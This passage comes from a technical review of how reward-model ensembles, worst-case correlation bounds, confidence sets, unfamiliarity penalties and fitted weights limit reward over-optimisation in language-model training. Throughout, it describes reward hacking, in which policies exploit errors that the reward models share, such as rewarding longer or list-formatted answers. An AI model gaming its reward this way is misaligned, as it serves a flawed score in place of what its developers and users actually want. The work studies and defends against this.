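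Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail only 2.3%. The count is small, and some of the 17 may have faulty reference answers. Shared failures still matter, because no weighted vote among the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong, and optimisation against an ensemble of reward models searches for responses that all its members misjudge.

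Some reported correlations exaggerate how much models share mistakes. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the unpredictable part of the outcome enters all three models' errors. If forecasters gave every evenly balanced event a probability of 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would correlate at 0.86 without any shared mistake in their reasoning.

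These studies measured answers, forecasts and verdicts, not the scores that reward models give to responses during training. A model that cannot solve a problem may still recognise a bad solution. The correlations are good evidence that different developers' models share weaknesses, but we cannot tell from them how far the models in a reward ensemble would share weaknesses after optimisation.

### Reports from AI developers

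The Google experiments are a laboratory comparison of rules for combining reward models in training. A December 2026 search of preprints found no later comparison of this kind, though it did not cover developers' system cards. Developers and other companies have published related work on panels that evaluate models without training them.

Kohli compared several ways of combining the nine judges. On the preference pairs, a majority vote was right 92.7% of the time. Weighting judges by their accuracy gave the same figure, as did a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates without labels. The best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, but identifying it required the correct answers. Weighting judges by the correlations between their errors improved on the majority vote here but did worse on another task.

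Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a policy with reward from a single grader and used three frontier models from different developers to check its answers. They tracked the criteria that the grader newly credited. Late in training on medical tasks, all three checkers rejected 65% of these credits when the grader was weak and 15–21% when it was strong. The weak grader made about seven times as many such errors, but both graders made nearly the same mix of errors, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. That similarity suggests shared weaknesses, though both graders were OpenAI models and the error categories were broad.

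Adding a grader from another model family can still help reveal over-optimisation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a medical policy trained on a list of criteria gained five points for coverage and lost 28 for appropriateness. A judge from the reward's own family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another family, failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterwards. An ensemble containing both judges could have used that growing disagreement, whereas one from a single family might have missed much of it.

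### Why the simulations were more favourable

The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. Coste and colleagues used random label noise, which, unlike human taste, gave the ensemble members no common preference to learn. In the Reddit data, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model could extend that preference to lengths the annotators had never judged.

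Eisenstein and colleagues also trained for far longer than most runs in the 2023 simulation, with 20,000 steps at each penalty on the assistant and Reddit tasks. They argue that partway through training, a policy may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its distance from the starting policy, so exploits that would appear in a longer run can be absent from a short one. But the simulated ensembles also worked in the longest runs, so training length is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

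A lack of variety in the Google ensembles cannot explain the difference. The better ones combined models from different pretraining runs, so all else equal they should have shared fewer errors than the simulated ensembles.

The kind of error also helps to explain why the rules performed so similarly on human data. Cautious rules lose their advantage over the mean when all the reward models in an ensemble reward the same feature. The Reddit experiments contained both individual and shared errors: ensembles beat single reward models at every size, but the policy trained on an ensemble still wrote summaries twice as long.

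## Tests of plausible sets and weights fixed from outside the ensemble

If all members of an ensemble share an error, their scores cannot reveal it, so the evidence has to come from outside the ensemble. Researchers have tried four sources: an assumed correlation with the true reward, statistical limits on what the preference data support, a penalty on unfamiliar responses, and weights fitted to a few hundred graded prompts. Each can catch some errors that averaging misses. Fitted weights clearly beat equal ones in most tests, but the method that assumes a correlation often made policies worse when the assumption was inaccurate.

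### Worst-case rewards at a stated correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a proxy reward by its correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's own responses. The two rewards may differ by any amount on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which is where over-optimisation causes harm. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use this description to define the plausible set as every reward function with correlation r to the proxy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set.

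The worst member has an exact formula. Rescale the proxy p and the true reward R so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let L(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), and let a be the average of p under the new policy. Every reward function in the set then has the form

R = r·p + √(1 − r²)·e

where e is an error with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with p. The first term earns the policy r·a. An opponent who picks e will make it lowest where the policy has raised probabilities for reasons that p does not explain, so e is proportional to −(L − 1 − a·p). This gives

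R*(y) = r·p(y) − √(1 − r²)·(L(y) − 1 − a·p(y)) / √(χ² − a²)

worst-case true reward = r·a − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − a²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

If the policy sets L = 1 + a·p, the second term vanishes and every reward function in the set gives the same gain, r·a. This works until the lowest-scoring response reaches zero probability. Beyond that point, the best L is still a linear function of the score, cut off at zero. With a KL penalty, L grows exponentially with the score, so a rare response with an inflated score can much more easily end up with most of the policy's probability.

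In the toy case from the first section, the flawed reward model has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality. The worst-case policy gives the odd response 4.5% of the time and has an average quality of 0.878, whereas quality fell to 0.555 under a weak KL penalty. The solution is the same for any assumed r between 0 and 0.999.

The set is wide enough to include severe shared errors. If r is 0.9 and the reference policy gives a response once in 10,000 times, the true reward of that response can be about 44 standard deviations below r·p. Developers can therefore guard against rare exploits without finding them first, but they have to know r. In the earlier example with response D, which both reward models overrated, the mean score has a correlation of −1/3 with the true reward, so any positive r would be wrong.

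Overstating r invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a policy has a = 1 and χ² = 2. If r is 0.9, its true reward is at least 0.46 standard deviations above the reference policy's, but if r is really 0.5, it could be 0.37 below. (An earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, (1/r)·(a − √((1 − r²)χ²)), is slightly looser, giving 0.43 for r = 0.9.) Understating r should only make the policy too cautious, since the reference policy has a worst-case value of zero for any r.

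Liu and colleagues did not follow this theory closely in their experiments. They trained policies on four simulated control tasks, assuming nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows the true reward for some of them (higher is better).

| Task | Reference policy | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −1,428 | −733 | −1,399 | −1,337 |
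| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 0.13 | 8.24 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.01 | −18.48 | −19.21 | −11.01 | −11.05 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −79.7 | −169.3 | −113.5 | −51.7 | −48.2 |

The trained policy beat the reference policy in only 13 of the 36 combinations of task and r. Some of the worst results occurred at low values of r, which should have been safe. The likely cause is imperfect training. The method estimates L with a classifier trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and errors in L distort the penalty.

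Liu and colleagues chose r for each task by comparing worst-case values, without using the true reward. The chosen policies beat the reference policy on all four tasks and on a language task. But the computed worst-case values were all negative, from −0.10 standard deviations on the language task to −268 on traffic control, so the guarantee never ruled out a loss.

The language task used a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The reference policy had a true reward of 15.97. A policy trained on a reward model ensemble reached 16.12, the max-min policy reached 16.32, and the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, reached 16.51. The ensemble policy had the highest proxy reward of the four but the smallest gain in true reward. However, the gaps are small, and Laidlaw and colleagues had tuned their method's penalty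 on the true reward.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' own language experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and an ordinary KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. Using a well-tuned penalty mattered far more than the choice of divergence.

Liu and colleagues also tried a linear variant with a smaller set, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. The worst-case values for this variant were positive on the traffic and pandemic tasks, at 0.20 and 0.65. The true rewards also depended on commute time and political cost, which the proxies left out. When the worst-case calculation included those features, the values fell to −0.12 and −0.17. If developers used the ensemble members' scores as the features, the set would contain only weighted sums of those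 scores, and an error shared by every member would again lie outside it.

Developers can estimate r by grading a sample of the reference policy's responses. With a sample correlation of 0.4, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55 for 100 graded responses and from 0.35 to 0.45 for 1,000, if the scores are roughly normal. Before calculating r, developers should subtract each prompt's average from both rewards, because otherwise the correlation could come entirely from some prompts being easier than others, which the policy cannot change.

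### Confidence sets around a fitted reward

An older approach takes the plausible set from the preference data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(y) of known features φ(y). For a language model, these would be the outputs of the last layer before the score. They fit weights θ̂ to the comparisons and treat θ as plausible if its score differences on the compared pairs are within a root-mean-square distance ε of those given by θ̂.

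For a policy with average features φ̄, the lowest plausible score is

θ̂·(φ̄ − v) − ε·√((φ̄ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄ − v))

The vector v is a baseline, and Σ measures how much the compared responses differed along each combination of features. The full method adds a small constant to Σ to make it invertible. The penalty is large when the policy moves in a direction along which the compared responses seldom differed.

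In the earlier example, annotators never compared helpful answers with refusals, so the penalty for changing the share of refusals is enormous. If v describes the reference policy's average response, the policy keeps refusing about as often as before and improves within each group. A baseline also cancels the free constant. Without one, a feature common to every response would add a huge penalty, because no comparison can reveal its weight.

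Zhu and colleagues prove that this caution can be necessary. In their example with four responses, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developers collect. The cautious policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

The set may be too wide to use in practice. Apart from a constant factor, ε is

(2 + e^s + e^(−s))·√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

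where s is the largest possible score, d is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of error. If scores can reach 5, the first factor is about 150. With 1,000 features, bringing ε down to 0.1 would then take over two billion comparisons. Developers can choose a smaller ε by hand, but then they lose the guarantee.

More data also cannot correct a wrong choice of features. Suppose annotators see only short answers and prefer the longer ones, but extra length stops helping after 300 words. A linear model might estimate a gain of 0.010 points per word with a margin of 0.004. The lowest plausible gain is then 0.006 points per word, so the cautious policy still lengthens its answers without limit. Collecting more short answers narrows the margin without showing that the gain stops at 300 words.

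Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not work directly when the reward is a full neural network, and they suggest approximations such as a penalty for moving away from the original policy. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) applies the same kind of confidence region to the last-layer features of a trained network. The method needs only one reward model, and the computation per response grows with the square of the number of features. It still relies on the assumption about features, since two responses that the network represents identically get the same score and the same uncertainty.

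### Caution towards unfamiliar responses

A response can be unfamiliar to a reward model even when every member of an ensemble overrates it equally. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar responses in best-of-n. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. On a new response, the predictor's squared error measures unfamiliarity, and they subtract a multiple of it from the score. Robotics and game researchers have used similar errors to reward an agent for exploring.

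Methods based on disagreement rely on a different assumption. For example, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes that disagreement among value estimates and among annotators limits how wrong the reward can be. This assumption fails when all the estimates and annotators share the same error. Yu and colleagues assume instead that the reward model is reliable on familiar responses.

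They sampled answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the predictor only on its answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. Training required the problems but no grades for the answers. The table shows accuracy at the best number of samples, then at 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
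| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the over-optimisation. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best. The penalty limits the damage from a poor reward model, but it can't be used to detect when the reward model has become useless. Giving the penalty 60–80% of the combined weight worked best on GSM8K, while 100% would have been better on BigBench-Hard. Developers need some graded answers to find out which weight works best.

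Part of the gain may come from answer format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. It also lacked the required marker before its final answer, which made it unusual. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is far below what guessing would score on its many multiple-choice questions, so the reward model was probably selecting responses from which the grader could not extract an answer. Avoiding such responses is useful but easier than detecting bad reasoning.

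Two ablations suggest that the method depends on how the predictor learns. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network worked much worse, reaching at most 74.9% on GSM8K at 512 samples. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but led to worse answer choices, apparently because they also learned to predict the features of unusual responses.

A penalty on unfamiliar responses would have missed some of the exploits in the Google experiments. Summaries twice the usual length should register as unfamiliar. But about 8% of the replies in the preference data were already lists, so the predictor would have been trained on many of them, and a policy that turned half its replies into lists would incur little penalty. The method scores each response separately, so it cannot detect that a familiar kind of response has become too common. A chi-squared or KL penalty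 can detect this because it compares whole distributions.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the penalty beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log n). The proof relies on strong assumptions about the reward model and the predictor, so it mainly shows that the idea can work.

### Weights fitted to graded prompts

The most direct outside evidence is a sample of responses with known true rewards. Wang and colleagues use such a sample to fit the weights of a logarithmic pool. For each calibration prompt, one model writes a set of candidate answers, and every model in the pool scores them. The algorithm picks each candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of its weighted total score. It then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the average true reward, with an optional penalty on very large weights. The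 weights may be negative and need not sum to one.

Their first test combined a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with an artificial reward model, whose accuracy they could set exactly, on multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA. They fitted the two weights on 200 questions and tested the pool on the other 4,041. The vision-language model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampled, and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The pool generally did better than either component. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, its fitted weight became negative, so the pool could still use its preferences to help rule answers out.

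Bickel's rule cannot use that information. Even if the reward model is always wrong and completely certain, the rule gives it at least 37% of the weight when there are two distributions. The pool is then right at most 63% as often as the vision-language model, or about 40% of the time. Fitted weights constrained to be non-negative would give the reward model zero weight.

The second test used GSM8K and four small language models. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and all four scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119. The table gives accuracy averaged over sample sizes from 20 to 200.

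| Model writing the answers | One random answer | Equal weights | Best simple rule | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The simple rules picked the answer with the highest score from one of the models, or the highest sum of all four scores. Developers would need graded answers to know which rule was best. For the three weaker writers, fitted weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 points but beat the best simple rule by only 1 to 3. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning which model to trust.

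The fitted weights were far outside Bickel's limits. When Qwen2 was writing, the weights were −9.4 for Gemma, −2.4 for Qwen2, 1.9 for Qwen3 and 35.0 for Phi, the strongest of the four. When Phi was writing, they were between 4.7 and 8.8, and equal weights did just as well as the fitted ones.

The best weight for a model can be negative even if the model is usually right. Suppose two reward models answer yes-or-no questions, and the margins by which they score the correct answer above the wrong one are normally distributed with means of 1 and 0.5, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The first model is right 84% of the time and the second 69%. Weights in the ratio 2 to −1 raise accuracy to 87%, because subtracting the second model's score cancels much of the error they share. Equal weights lower it to 79%. Bickel's rule can put at most 63% of the weight on the better model, which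 still gives only 80%.

This cancellation fails when all the models are equally good and equally correlated. Wang and colleagues show that the best achievable accuracy is then

Φ(√k / σ)

where k is the number of independent models that the correlated ones are worth (at most two when their correlation is 0.5), Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and each lead has mean 1 and standard deviation σ. If one model is right 69% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, five models reach 74% and no number of them can exceed 76%. Five independent models would reach 87%. Labels cannot raise this ceiling, because every model contains the same shared error in the same proportion to the signal. Weights that cancelled the error would also cancel the signal.

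Weights fitted on few prompts can also be unreliable. In the same normal model, the best weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the average leads. When Wang and colleagues estimated both from their 200 problems, the weights gave 43.4% accuracy when Gemma wrote the answers, no better than choosing an answer at random. The four models' scores overlapped so much that small errors in the covariance matrix produced large errors in its inverse. Fitting the weights directly to the true reward avoided this, but a weight of 35 is still risky because a flaw that raises Phi's average log-probability by 0.1 would multiply the answer's odds by 33.

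The calibration answers also come from one policy. With 200 candidates for each of 200 prompts, an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear only about four times. So if optimisation made the exploit common, developers would have to refit the weights on new graded answers.

### The price of labels and the size of the set

These methods need very different amounts of outside information, and each fails differently when it allows for too few or too many possible errors.

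| Method | Cost in true labels | Too narrow | Too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated correlation | About 1,000 graded responses to estimate r within 0.05 | An overstated r hides possible losses | An understated r keeps the policy near the reference policy in theory, but it made some trained policies worse |
| Confidence set | None beyond the preference comparisons | Missing features put the true reward outside the set | The penalty outweighs real differences in quality |
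| Caution | None to train the predictor, some to set the penalty | Familiar exploits pass | The most ordinary response wins, even if a better one is available |
| Fitted weights | 200 prompts with known answers | Limits on the weights prevent models from cancelling each other's errors | Large weights fit accidents of the calibration prompts |

The work of grading candidates depends on the task. For mathematics, 200 reference answers are enough to grade every candidate automatically. For open-ended writing, annotators might have to judge all 40,000 candidates separately, although using fewer candidates per prompt would reduce the work.

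Labels could also supply the limits that Bickel's rule needs. Suppose annotators compare 100 list-formatted replies with plain ones and prefer the list five times. A 95% upper limit on the chance that they prefer a list is then about 10%. If every reward model gives a higher chance, the rule returns 10%. But the observed rate of 5% is probably closer to the truth, and calculating it requires neither the rule nor the reward models. Developers would also have to suspect a problem with lists before they could collect those labels.
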